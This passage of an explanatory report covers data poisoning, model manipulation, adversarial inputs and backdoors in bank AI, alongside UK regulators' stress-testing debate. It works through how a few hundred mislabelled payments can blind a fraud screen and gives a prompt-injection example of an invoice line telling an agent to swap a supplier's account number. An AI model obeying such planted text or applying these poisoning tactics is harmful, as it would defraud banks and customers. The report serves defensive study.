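# Corrupted training data, manipulated models and adversarial inputs as failure modes of AI in critical financial services

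## What AI does in critical financial services and three ways it can be made to fail

Banks, insurers, exchanges, payment firms and investment managers use artificial intelligence (AI) to spot fraudulent payments, score credit applications, price insurance, forecast prices and answer customers. Most of these systems rely on machine learning, in which a program works out its own rules from past examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. This helps when the patterns are too many or too changeable to write down, but it also creates weaknesses that ordinary software lacks. Someone can change the rules by altering the examples, or change the finished model directly if they have access to it. An outsider who can do neither may still find an input that the model gets wrong.

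The study of these attacks is called adversarial machine learning. The first attacks that corrupted training data targeted worm detectors in 2006 and spam filters in 2008, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In finance, the harm an attack could do depends on what the model is used for. Some models are used in critical market functions, which are services whose disruption would harm the wider financial system. These include payments, clearing (working out and guaranteeing what each party to a trade owes), settlement (the final exchange of cash and securities) and market-making (standing ready to buy and sell so that others can trade).

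### What financial firms use AI for

Some of the most detailed figures come from the UK, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) have surveyed firms since 2019. They published the fourth edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The trend is uncertain because, as the regulators cautioned, the respondents and scope changed between editions. The survey was also voluntary, and Berchem (2026), in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, was still urging firms to complete it in July. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a separate government survey from early 2025 that found 21% adoption in finance and real estate.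 Across the economy, larger firms adopt AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones, which probably explains much of the gap.

Financial firms use very different kinds of AI. The established kind takes a row of numbers and returns a number. A decision tree, for example, sorts cases through a chain of yes-or-no questions, and gradient boosting adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) reported that some lenders used boosted trees to pre-screen and score applicants, set prices and provision for losses, although the use of AI in credit risk management as a whole was still at an early stage. Trading firms used decision trees to improve the forecasts behind their algorithms. Fraud detection was among the most common uses in the 2024 survey, with 64% of firms using AI for it or planning to.

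Language models are newer. They train on huge amounts of text and produce text, and firms usually rent them from vendors. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for instance by placing an order or sending a payment. Generative AI, which includes language models, made up 56% of the systems that firms reported in 2026, and 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had deployed agents. Most of those agents advise people. 46% of firms had agents that carry out actions within preset rules, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, or planned to in the following year, DIGIT reports. The Bank has nevertheless warned that more autonomous AI could amplify volatility and liquidity pressures as it spreads through payments and trading, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over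 autonomous financial AI* (2026).

So the typical new system is a language model in a back office. That seems to hold outside Britain too. In the Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), four of the five most common uses are back-office functions, led by process automation. But the number of systems is a poor guide to where the danger lies. UK firms rated only about 7% of their systems as highly material, down from 16% in 2024, although the number of such systems rose. Ten firms accounted for 43% of all reported systems, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). The same article reports that outside suppliers provide over half of the systems that firms consider most important. Only 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of third-party systems, against 77% for systems they had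 built themselves. Many firms would therefore have trouble checking whether a model they depend on has changed since they bought it.

### One payment through a fraud screen

Suppose a bank customer sends £900 to someone they have never paid before. A fraud screen has a fraction of a second to allow, hold or block the payment, and the outcome depends on work that began months earlier.

The bank first collects a row of data for every past payment. The columns, such as the amount, the hour, the device and the age of the receiving account, are the model's features. Each row also needs a label, "fraud" or "genuine". Labels are harder to get than features because they come from customers' complaints and investigators' findings, often weeks later. A fraud that nobody reports is recorded as genuine.

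Engineers then train the model on past payments. Each payment has features *x* and a label *y* (1 for fraud, 0 for genuine). The model turns the features into a score between 0 and 1, *f*(*x*; *θ*), where *θ* stands for the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that fix its behaviour. Training searches for the *θ* that minimises the average error between *f*(*xᵢ*; *θ*) and *yᵢ* over all the training payments *i*. Engineers test the trained model on payments they held back, then deploy it by copying the model file and its configuration to the live system. The configuration includes the scores at which the bank will act.

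When the £900 payment arrives, the model gives it a score of 0.35. If the bank holds payments above 0.6 for an analyst and blocks those above 0.9, this one goes through without human review. If the customer doesn't complain within a few weeks, the bank records the payment as genuine and adds it to the data for the next round of training.

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey led from the University of Sydney, divide a financial model's life into three stages: training and updating; deployment and inference (inference means scoring new cases); and operation, monitoring and feedback. They stress that these stages form a loop. A model's output triggers an automatic action, which shapes the next batch of data. The next model trains on that batch, so a small error can last much longer than the payment that caused it.

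### Where each failure enters

The notation makes the three failures easy to tell apart, because each one changes a different part of it.

Training-data corruption is any change, accidental or deliberate, to the pairs (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*) a model learns from that makes the model wrong. Data poisoning is the deliberate form. Zeng and colleagues distinguish attacks on the labels, attacks on the features and the insertion of whole false records. Vassilev and colleagues also describe clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker contributes records but does not control their labels. An outside fraudster is in roughly this position, able to send as many payments as they can afford while the bank decides how to label the payments. However, a customer working with the fraudster can influence the label by never complaining about the payment.

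Model manipulation changes *θ* or the updates, files and configuration around it. The NIST taxonomy calls the main form model poisoning and locates it mostly in the supply chain and in federated learning. In the supply chain, a supplier, or an intruder at a supplier, adds malicious code to a model before the bank receives it. In federated learning, several institutions train a shared model without pooling their customers' records. Each participant trains on its own data and sends only the resulting changes in the weights to a central server. The server cannot inspect the data behind an update, which a dishonest participant can exploit. Some manipulation requires no knowledge of machine learning. If an intruder edits the configuration to raise the score required to block a payment from 0.9 to 0.99, many payments that the bank meant to block will instead wait for an analyst.

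An adversarial input is crafted to make a working, unaltered model give the wrong output. The attacker changes only the new *x*, not the training data or the model. NIST calls this evasion. Our fraudster might split the £900 into smaller sums or let the receiving account age for a few months before using it. An attack on a language model can use prompt injection, in which the model receives text as data but obeys it as an instruction. For example, an invoice might contain a line telling the agent that reads it to replace the supplier's account number. Zeng and colleagues place prompt injection in their third stage, together with faked faces that deceive identity checks. A forged face is also an adversarial input if a sound verification model accepts it.

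Backdoors span these categories. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. A fraud screen with a backdoor might give a low score to any payment whose reference contains a certain string, and score every other payment normally. An attacker can plant the backdoor by poisoning data or manipulating the model, but must also present the trigger to the live system. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and live inputs.

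| Step on the payment's path | Stage in Zeng and colleagues | What can enter | Nearest NIST term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting and labelling data | Training and updating | Training-data corruption | Data poisoning (attacks only) |
| Training the model and supplying its files | Training and updating | Model manipulation | Model poisoning |
| Scoring a new payment | Deployment and inference | Adversarial input | Evasion |
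| A language model reading documents or using tools | Operation, monitoring and feedback | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| Retraining on outcomes | Training and updating again | Training-data corruption | Data poisoning (attacks only) |

The Sydney survey lists seventeen subtypes of attack across the three stages: three of data poisoning, three of model poisoning, four of adversarial attack on a model's decisions, four of prompt injection and three of faked identity. These counts reflect what researchers have published and do not show how often banks encounter each kind. Several of the experiments it covers used images or synthetic data, and their application to finance is argued by analogy.

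### Accidents, attacks and threat models

Much training-data corruption is accidental. A data supplier switches a field from pounds to pence, a nightly job loads the same day twice, or a new team reads the labelling guide differently from the old one. Models can change by accident too, as when an engineer deploys last month's file. The NIST taxonomy excludes these accidents because it covers only deliberate interference. A bank has to consider both, because when scores begin to look odd, the staff who must decide whether to trust the model do not yet know whether the cause is a broken feed or an intruder.

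The difference between accidents and attacks still matters when judging evidence. Accidental errors are often easy to detect. For example, a switch from pounds to pence makes every amount a hundred times larger, and a simple range check will catch it. An attacker chooses which records to change so that such checks pass. With the same number of changes, a well-informed attacker can do at least as much damage as chance would do on average, and usually more. A bank can therefore use an experiment with random errors to learn about accidents, but the result is only a lower bound on the damage a skilled attacker could do.

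Any claim that an attacker can fool a model needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources they have.

NIST groups attacks by whether the attacker's goal is to compromise availability, integrity or privacy. Privacy attacks extract a model's training data or its workings but leave its outputs correct, so they fall outside the three failures. They can still help an attacker cause one of these failures, because an attacker with a close copy of a model can test adversarial inputs on the copy in private.

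Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most submit inputs and observe the results. Grey-box attacks lie between the two. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the worst possible adversary, so a successful one does not show that an outsider could do the same. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical. They also single out finance as a field where the grey-box assumption that the attacker knows which features the model uses is important.

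*Access.* The attacker may control some training data, the model, the live inputs or the source code, including the open-source libraries the code relies on. Alternatively, the attacker may only be able to send queries.

The attacker's *budget* covers money and time, and also how much the attacker can alter before someone notices or the alteration defeats its own purpose. Zeng and colleagues argue that general research on adversarial machine learning neglects such limits, which are tight in finance. Falsified accounts still have to add up, and a trader who wants to distort a price has to commit real money to the market.

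A fraud gang and a dishonest employee at a software vendor differ greatly on these four counts. The gang wants certain payments to pass, sees only which ones do, controls only its own transactions and loses an account whenever a trial fails. The employee may know the model completely and be able to edit its file, and mainly risks being discovered. A defence that stops the gang may therefore do nothing to stop the employee.

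Criminals also use AI to find vulnerabilities in ordinary software. This is a separate problem from attacks on a bank's own models, which may not be involved at all, although breaking into a server is one way to reach a model file. Surveys tend to group the two problems together. In the 2026 UK survey, 57% of respondents rated the risk of large-scale exploitation of "AI-related cyber threats" as high or severe today, and 80% expected it to be high or severe over the next one to three years, according to DIGIT. That category is broad enough to include both problems, so the figures do not measure how many firms worry about a poisoned model.

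### Outages and wrong answers

UK regulators expect each firm to identify its important business services, those whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to customers or markets. For each one, the firm sets an impact tolerance, the most disruption it may accept, usually expressed as a length of time. A bank might decide, for example, that customers can go without outgoing payments for at most one day. A critical market function operates across the financial system rather than within one firm, so trouble at a single bank affects it only if the harm spreads, perhaps because other banks are waiting for money they are owed.

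A limit in hours suits an availability failure, in which the service stops. Payments queue, error messages appear and customers call, so everyone can agree on when the disruption began. In an integrity failure, the service keeps running but its outputs are wrong. A corrupted fraud screen still returns a score between 0 and 1 for every payment, on time and in the right format, so there is no obvious start time from which to count the hours.

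NIST defines these terms slightly differently. Its taxonomy lists some data poisoning under availability, because it considers users to have lost reliable access to a service if its model has become useless. Staff in a bank's control room would see the same event as an integrity failure, because the system would still be producing outputs. The control-room definition is more useful for resilience, which depends heavily on whether anyone notices the failure.

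Tampering with a fraud model may barely change its overall accuracy. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its model catches 800 of the frauds and wrongly stops 2,000 genuine payments, which makes 2,200 mistakes and an accuracy of 99.78%. If tampering cuts the number of frauds caught to 600, missed fraud doubles from 200 to 400, but accuracy falls only to 99.76%. A competent bank would track the share of fraud it catches instead, but it can calculate that share only when the labels arrive weeks later. The bank also gets less warning of missed fraud than of wrongly blocked payments, because customers complain the same day when their genuine payments are blocked, and fraudsters don't complain when theirs go through. If the cause is a backdoor, both measures may barely change, because the model fails only on the attacker's own payments.

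Monitoring is the obvious remedy, but DIGIT notes that only around half of the firms that completed the full UK survey reported ongoing monitoring, although 94% had firm-wide AI policies or standards. Retraining can make matters worse, because missed fraud that nobody reports is recorded as a genuine payment in the data the bank uses to train and test its next model. A bank can switch to a fallback, such as an older rule set or manual review, but only after someone concludes that the model is wrong. After restoring the service, the bank also has to establish when the errors began and review the payments it has let through since then, which an ordinary outage would not require.

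## Four views of the danger and what should be done about it

Few people who study AI in finance deny that someone could corrupt or fool a bank's model, but opinions differ on how much money and attention the problem deserves when banks also have to deal with outages, scams, hacked servers and falling markets. Some want new tests designed for AI. Others think the existing rules are enough if regulators apply them properly and keep them up to date. A third group expects attackers to take easier routes than tampering with a model, and a fourth worries more about failures that need no attacker. These positions overlap, and some names appear under more than one.

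### Tests designed for AI

The demand for new tests comes mainly from Parliament. The Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, made it in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, replied for the Bank in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). She quotes the key recommendation, that the Bank and the FCA must conduct AI-specific stress tests to make firms ready for "AI-driven market shocks". According to FStech's *Treasury Committee demands AI stress tests as finance sector risks crisis*, the MPs complained that the authorities' "wait-and-see" approach exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, told Reuters she was not confident that the system was prepared for a major AI incident.

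Some of the reasons for that doubt appear in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the transcript of a hearing the previous October. Hillier asked whether the FCA would notice if a rogue piece of data got into a model. David Geale, the FCA's executive director of payments and digital finance, did not think it would. He said the FCA would look at the outcomes and, if those went wrong, would expect the firm to trace and fix the cause. Another MP asked about contingency plans for an AI-driven crash. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which watches for risks to the whole financial system, replied that the Bank had run a stress test of the entire market. He said that test had not been about AI, though a future one could be.

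These answers gave the MPs a fair argument for testing. If regulators can't see corrupted data going in, and bad outcomes such as missed fraud take weeks to show up, a test is one of the few ways to learn in advance how a firm would cope.

But a market shock is much broader than an attack on a model. The term would also cover trading algorithms that all sell at once and, arguably, a collapse in the share prices of AI companies. The regulators could test for either without simulating an attack on a model, so the recommendation is weaker support for testing the three failures than it first appears.

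In *Monsters in the deep*, a speech at the University of Exeter, Hall (2024) considered future trading algorithms that use deep neural networks, which turn inputs into outputs through many layers of adjustable weights. He began with a well-known 2014 experiment in which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy showed that a change too small for a person to see could make a network classify a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with very high confidence. Hall asked whether a tiny change in market prices could similarly flip a trading signal from "buy" to "strong sell", through bad luck or because somebody intended it.

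Goodfellow and his two co-authors explained the effect as the sum of many small changes. Suppose a trading signal is a weighted sum of 400 inputs, *s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₄₀₀*x*₄₀₀, and every weight is either 0.5 or −0.5. An attacker moves each input by 0.01, downwards where the weight is positive and upwards where it is negative. Every change lowers the signal, which falls by 400 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 2 in total. Random errors of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the signal by about 0.5 × 0.01 × √400 = 0.1. The attacker therefore moves the signal twenty times as far without changing any single input by more. A neural network is more complicated than a weighted sum, but the three researchers argued that it behaves enough like one for the same thing to happen.

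A stress test that replays the 2008 crisis or adds random noise to prices is very unlikely to hit on such a combination. Hall therefore wanted test designers to search for the inputs that a model handles worst, because managers and regulators cannot rely on neural networks to respond smoothly. He wanted the tests to examine how an algorithm reacts to events as well as whether the firm stays solvent. He also wanted firms to repeat the tests, because an algorithm that keeps learning may start to react differently. Human oversight would help less here than with photographs. Anyone can see that the panda is still a panda, but a trader who sees a sudden sell signal would find it extremely hard to tell an error from real information in the pattern of prices.

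Hall was speaking for himself, and about systems that did not yet exist. He cited a Dutch regulator's survey of proprietary trading firms (which trade with their own money). Their machine learning was mostly linear and logistic regression, which are much simpler than neural networks. He believed that firms used deep learning to research trading signals and then put those signals into more predictable algorithms. Nearly a year later, in April 2025, the Bank of England reported that autonomous AI trading models still did not appear to be in widespread use. Hall's tests may therefore find little at present. The better argument for them is that they will take time to develop, and firms could adopt autonomous models before the tests are ready.

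### Existing rules, applied and adapted

Breeden's letter of 1 April 2026 flatly rejected the charge of "wait and see". The committee published it two weeks later with the replies of the Treasury and the FCA, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). Breeden's argument relies on technology-neutral rules, which set out what a firm must achieve and let it choose the tools. For instance, the Bank's 2023 principles for managing model risk apply to both simple pricing formulas and neural networks, although the Bank deliberately included factors that matter for AI. The Bank planned to build on those principles in 2026, had made AI a supervisory priority for the year, and had discussed independent validation and continuous monitoring of models with the chief risk officers of some of the largest firms.

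The officials at the October hearing defended this approach mainly by citing the speed of change. Geale thought prescriptive rules would miss things as the technology moved on. Under the existing regime, a named senior manager is accountable for how a firm uses any kind of AI, which he saw as one reason firms were adopting it cautiously. Hall agreed that neutrality was valuable while so much remained uncertain, but added that "technology agnostic is not technology blind" and that the Bank could change its approach if AI created a really new kind of risk. Tom Mutton, a director at the Bank, compared models with trading books. Supervisors cannot check every position in a trading book, so they check the framework around it.

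Mutton also told the MPs that nobody could get errors down to zero, so regulators should assume that disruptive events will happen and ask how quickly firms can respond, recover and stay within their impact tolerances. This is sensible for most risks, because a regulator would not have enough staff to inspect every model the banks use.

It works less well for integrity failures, because somebody has to notice them first. The warning signs Geale mentioned included customer complaints and financial ombudsman cases. Those would probably expose a credit model that rejected good applicants, but not a fraud model that had begun letting thieves through. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, described a more direct check, comparing a model's inputs with its outputs and with what the firm expected. That could catch a broad change in behaviour, but probably not a backdoor.

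Breeden also pointed to support from the industry. In late 2025 the Bank held three roundtables, one with smaller and UK-focused banks, one with global banks and one with insurers, and participants backed the existing framework. This is useful evidence that firms can work with the rules, but weaker evidence that the rules are sufficient, because the Bank had convened the meetings to learn what might be holding back firms' use of AI, and the participants would bear the cost of any new requirements. Even so, Breeden also took from the meetings that risk management would have to evolve as firms deployed more complex AI. When the Bank and the FCA asked for views in 2022, many respondents likewise saw no regulatory barriers to safe adoption, but some were concerned about the growing use of third-party models and data.

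Breeden and the MPs disagree less about stress testing than the tone of their exchange suggests. She agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis are valuable, and described three pieces of work at the Bank. It was studying how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and core financial markets. It was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests of the financial sector. It was also developing simulations with foreign counterparts to find out when AI trading agents might start to herd (buy and sell together). Of these, only the cyber and operational tests could obviously include a corrupted model. An industry group that the Bank co-chairs had already published two severe but plausible scenarios for firms to use in tests, but both concern attackers who use AI rather than attacks on the firms' own AI.

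Their remaining disagreement is largely about timing. Breeden wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but that the risks were likely to increase, potentially rapidly, and that the Bank would "not hesitate to act when justified". The FPC had asked for further work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. Her position holds up well if the Bank can see the change coming and has a test ready when it arrives. The MPs evidently doubted that the authorities would move fast enough. Their other main recommendation was that the Treasury should designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026, which would let UK regulators oversee them directly. More than a year after that regime began, the Treasury had not designated anyone.

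### Cheaper routes for attackers

Security practitioners often give attacks on models a lower priority than either of these camps does. The best-known explanation comes from *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023). A gradient is a list showing how much a model's output would change if each input changed slightly, so an attacker who has it knows which way to nudge every input. In the trading signal example, the gradient is the list of 400 weights. Much academic research assumes an attacker who can compute or estimate the gradient, but the paper argues that real attackers usually get what they want with much simpler tactics.

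One of their case studies concerned phishing pages, fake websites that criminals use to steal passwords. The criminals had got these pages past a commercial detector that judged websites by their appearance, using tricks such as cropping or blurring a company's logo. Another case study described the defences of a large social media company, where machine learning models were part of a system with several layers, so an attacker who fooled one model did not necessarily get past the rest of the system. The researchers wanted threat models to consider what an attack costs and earns, and to cover the whole system around a model.

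None of the case studies came from a bank, but the economic argument easily extends to banking. A fraudster who wants £900 can spend weeks learning how a fraud-screening model behaves, or he can call customers and persuade one to send the money from their own phone. The second method needs no knowledge of the model, and many of the signals the model uses, such as the device, will look normal.

In 2026 the authorities became preoccupied with another route, the use of AI to break into ordinary software. Andrew Bailey, the Governor of the Bank of England, chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally. In *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey (2026) warned that the most advanced AI models might materially change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk, enough to undermine confidence across the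 financial system. The FSB (2026) described these models' effect on cyber risk as the most immediate concern about them. Bailey asked governments to support the safe release of new models, and financial firms to make sure they could respond to attacks and recover from them.

Other institutions reached similar conclusions that summer. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors the EU's financial system, found that the models could discover large numbers of vulnerabilities, many of high or critical severity. The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) also acknowledges that data on real-world use are limited. The BIS, a bank owned by central banks, pointed out in July that financial firms depend on long chains of proprietary and open-source software, so more capable attackers could do harm far beyond a single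 institution. An IMF note from June attributes the danger less to new types of cyberattack than to AI speeding up the discovery of weaknesses in a system where many firms share the same infrastructure and suppliers.

Opinion had shifted quickly. As recently as the October 2025 hearing, Rusu told MPs that AI was making attacks faster, more numerous and more sophisticated, but that she saw only incremental changes in cybersecurity technology.

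Given all this, a bank with one more pound to spend on security should probably patch its servers first, which would also protect the training data and model files stored on them. But it is easy to read too much into this argument, because the phishing case is evidence that easy attacks on models succeed, as well as that attackers avoid difficult ones. The attacker cropped a logo by hand, without any mathematics, and this adversarial input worked on a commercial system.

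The routes also overlap, because an intruder who has broken into a server may be able to alter a model there. Ransomware suits an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed, but one who wants bad payments to go through for months has more reason to leave the system running and make its outputs slightly wrong.

The cost of an attack also changes over time. Apruzzese and colleagues wrote in 2023, when a gradient-based attack required a specialist. If AI now helps people with modest skills find flaws in software, it can presumably also help them write code that probes a fraud model. Deceiving someone by telephone may still be the cheapest method, but the gap in cost has probably narrowed.

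### Failure without an attacker

The fourth group would worry about AI in finance even if there were no criminals. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) set out the official UK version of this view in April 2025. It described a scenario in which many firms build on the same open-source components or data libraries. An undetected error in one of these could lead them all to misjudge the same risk and lend too cheaply. When the losses arrived, banks would cut back on lending together. The committee compared this with the years before 2008, when lenders and investors collectively mispriced the risk on debt.

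Some arithmetic shows why sharing matters. Suppose that *N* banks each estimate the default rate on similar loans, and that each bank's error has the same typical size, σ. If the correlation between any two banks' errors is ρ, the typical size of their average error is

σ √(1/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*)ρ).

With 20 banks and independent errors (ρ = 0), the system's error is 0.22σ, because one bank's recklessness offsets another's caution. If a shared component raises ρ to 0.5, the system's error more than triples to 0.72σ, even though each bank's model is as accurate as before. A bank can't detect this by testing its own model, because the test measures only σ.

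Hall made a related point to the MPs about 2008. Bundles of mortgages had earned high credit ratings because people assumed that defaults in different parts of the US were only weakly correlated. When the correlation rose sharply, some of the heaviest losers were institutions that had not realised how much depended on it.

In his speech, Hall described two imaginary algorithms that could cause trouble in markets while working as designed. The first, "Val", estimates what assets are worth and trades when prices differ from its estimates. If Val does well, investors move money to similar algorithms and human traders leave. Prices become more accurate, but the market comes to depend on one way of thinking and is less able to cope when conditions change. Hall compared this with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel laureates among its founders, which almost completely collapsed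 in 1998 after financial crises in Asia and Russia.

The second algorithm, "Flo", studies how other traders behave. It might learn that it earns most when markets are unstable, and so learn to amplify shocks. Nobody would notice this on a normal day. Val and Flo have sound data, unaltered weights and genuine prices as inputs, so neither has any of the three failures, and a search for tampering would find nothing.

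Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, has focused on the speed of such events. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *AI financial crises*, started from the choice every institution faces when a crisis threatens, whether to stay in the market or run. It is better to run first if the others are about to run, and otherwise to stay. AI systems that watch one another and decide within moments could settle on the same answer almost at once, so a crisis that used to develop over days or weeks might take minutes or hours. The proposed remedies include giving the authorities their own AI systems, linked directly to those of the banks, and automatic emergency lending. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the ESRB's scientific committee, also singled out speed, along with the similarity of models and the small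 number of suppliers.

Evidence of concentration among suppliers is easier to find than evidence of herding. Hall told the MPs that, in the 2024 UK survey, the three largest providers accounted for almost 75% of cloud services, 45% of models and about 30% of data. The share for models had nearly doubled since 2022. The FPC pointed to the July 2024 outage, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike interrupted banking and payment services. That failure was immediately obvious, but a faulty update to a widely used model could leave services running while causing them all to make the same errors.

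Herding remains largely a prediction. The FPC accepted that AI could also make markets more stable, for example by helping firms manage risk, and that more customised investment products might make investors' holdings less alike. Hall thought it quite possible that new models would increase diversity at first and reduce it later. He recommended stop limits and kill switches, which shut down an algorithm when it malfunctions. These protect the firm that uses them, but they might add to the problem if many firms pulled out of the same market at once.

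The first and fourth views are more compatible than their supporters tend to notice. Shared models matter to an attacker too, because corrupting one supplier's model could affect dozens of banks. The FPC raised this possibility when it described widely deployed models with common cyber vulnerabilities as a systemic weakness.

### Where the views part

Knowing which attacks work on real financial systems would settle much of the disagreement. The answer may differ for corrupted training data, manipulated models and adversarial inputs, since each requires a different kind of access. Those who expect attackers to go elsewhere would have to reconsider if an outsider with a small budget and a few dozen trial payments could reliably beat a fraud screen with several layers. Hall's worry about trading would be weaker if the attacks failed once the attacker had to pay for every price they moved. Danielsson's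 argument would hold in either case, since it doesn't depend on there being an attacker.

They also differ on how far the damage could spread. If one bank's fraud screen lets twice as many thieves through, that is a problem for the bank and its supervisor, and Breeden's approach looks adequate. An error would threaten a critical market function only if it spread through a shared supplier, similar reactions in a market or a loss of confidence. The FPC considers all three possible. Breeden judged in April that firms did not yet use advanced AI in a way that would allow such spread. The case for mandatory system-wide tests depends heavily on how long that remains true.

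Finally, a test might not reveal the failure. Hall described to the MPs an existing exercise in which a service goes down and firms have to show how they would recover and reconnect. That exercise would miss a corrupted model, because the model keeps running. A new AI-specific test would miss it too if the testers only checked that the service was still running. A cyber test of the kind Breeden wants to adapt could catch it if the scenario included wrong outputs and nobody told the bank's staff to expect them.

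## Can corrupted training data change a financial model unnoticed?

In experiments, researchers have changed fraud-detection models by corrupting a tiny part of their training data, often with no visible loss of accuracy. It is less clear that an outsider could do this to a model in use at a bank, because the attacker's payments would have to get past the existing model before they could enter the training data as genuine. Accidental corruption can do the same kind of damage without having to get past the model.

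### Labels, features and whole records

Label poisoning changes only the answers in the training data. For example, someone with access to a bank's case files might re-mark a group of confirmed frauds as genuine. Feature poisoning changes the facts recorded about each case. An employee at a data supplier could backdate the opening of accounts that received stolen money, and the next model would stop treating new accounts as a warning sign. Instance poisoning adds whole records, such as real payments that a fraudster sends between accounts they control. It is the most plausible type for an outsider because it requires no access to the bank's database.

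An attacker can corrupt training data to degrade a model's overall performance or to create a single blind spot. FS-ISAC, a body through which financial firms share information about cyber threats, follows NIST in calling the first availability poisoning and the second targeted poisoning (*Adversarial AI Frameworks*, 2024).

Broad damage is easier to notice. Zeng and colleagues describe an experiment by Kure and colleagues (2025), who swapped 5% of the labels at random in a set of insurance claims. The share of fraudulent claims that the model caught fell from 88% to 47%. According to the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), victims may detect label flipping through abnormal test errors, and an insurer with a clean test set would almost certainly notice a fall of that size. Gallagher and colleagues (2022), also in the Sydney survey, did not choose labels at random. They tested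 a trading model on past prices and swapped "buy" and "sell" in the 10% of cases that had earned the least. The retrained model's losses grew by more than 130%. A trading desk would notice that too, but perhaps only after it had lost money.

A thief usually wants a model to keep working for everyone else, so researchers measure backdoors differently from attacks that damage the whole model. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) studies models that read labelled examples when they score a case. It measures label flipping by the fall in overall accuracy, and a backdoor by how often the model classifies malicious cases containing the trigger as benign.

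### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

Training is already a search for the best weights *θ*, and the attacker solves another optimisation problem around it. If *D* is the bank's clean data and *P* is the set of poisoned records, the attacker wants to

choose *P* from *B* to maximise *G*(*θ̂*(*P*)),

where *θ̂*(*P*) is the *θ* that minimises Σ *L*(*f*(*x*; *θ*), *y*) over all records (*x*, *y*) in *D* and *P*.

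Here *L* is the error on one record, and *B* contains every set of records that the attacker has the resources and access to insert. *G* measures how well the trained model serves the attacker, for instance by counting the future thefts it would let through. The attacker influences *θ* only by choosing *P*, which the bank then uses to train its own model.

Attackers usually can't find the exact solution, because they would have to retrain the model to test each candidate *P*, and they rarely have the bank's model or data. Most practical attacks therefore use a stand-in model or simple rules of thumb. If the target is narrow enough, though, anyone can work out the effect of training by hand.

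### A hundred payments in a million

Suppose a fraud model trains on 1,000,000 payments. One narrow pattern, perhaps transfers of £400 to £450 sent at night to accounts less than a month old, covers 40 fraudulent payments and 10 legitimate ones. A decision tree that gives this pattern its own branch will give matching payments a fraud score of 80%, because 40 of the 50 in the training data were fraudulent. The bank blocks any payment that scores above 50%, so it blocks these payments.

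Now an attacker adds *k* payments of the same pattern, all labelled honest. The score becomes 40/(50 + *k*), which drops below 50% once *k* exceeds 30. With 100 added payments, the score is 40/150, or 27%, and all payments that fit the pattern pass.

The added payments are 0.01% of the data, and overall accuracy barely changes. On the original million payments, the old model wrongly blocked 10 honest payments that fit this pattern, while the new one lets 40 frauds through. Those 30 extra mistakes lower accuracy by 0.003 percentage points. If the bank tests both models on records that include the poison, the corrupted model looks better. The old model appears to make 110 mistakes because it also blocks the 100 added payments, while the new one still makes 40.

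The example leaves out some difficulties for the attacker. The bank already blocks this pattern, so the attacker can't just send 100 such payments. They would need either write access to the records or account holders who confirm each payment when the bank calls. Or they could start with payments the model already accepts and gradually move towards the pattern they want. Engineers also often stop a model from drawing conclusions from very small groups. The model would then combine these 50 payments with similar ones, and the attacker would have to add more.

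### Experiments on bank data

In 2023, Paladini, Monti and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano published *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, which they believed was the first study of poisoning against fraud detectors. They used about 476,000 transfers from an Italian bank, made in late 2014 and early 2015. Real frauds were scarce, so they added artificial ones until about 1% of the transfers were fraudulent. They built six detectors with common methods and retrained them every one or two weeks.

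The simulated attacker had malware on the devices of thirty customers, and could watch their payments and send new ones. For each victim, the attacker drew up a payment that matched the person's usual amounts and hours, then scored it with a stand-in detector trained on the bank's older data. If the stand-in flagged the payment, the attacker lowered the amount and tried again. The stand-in rejected about nine candidates in ten when the attacker had limited knowledge of the bank's system, and the attacker sent the rest to the bank. If the bank's own detector caught a payment, the bank froze the victim's account. Otherwise, it recorded the theft as a genuine payment and later trained on it. The attacker then tried larger sums, and carried on for two months.

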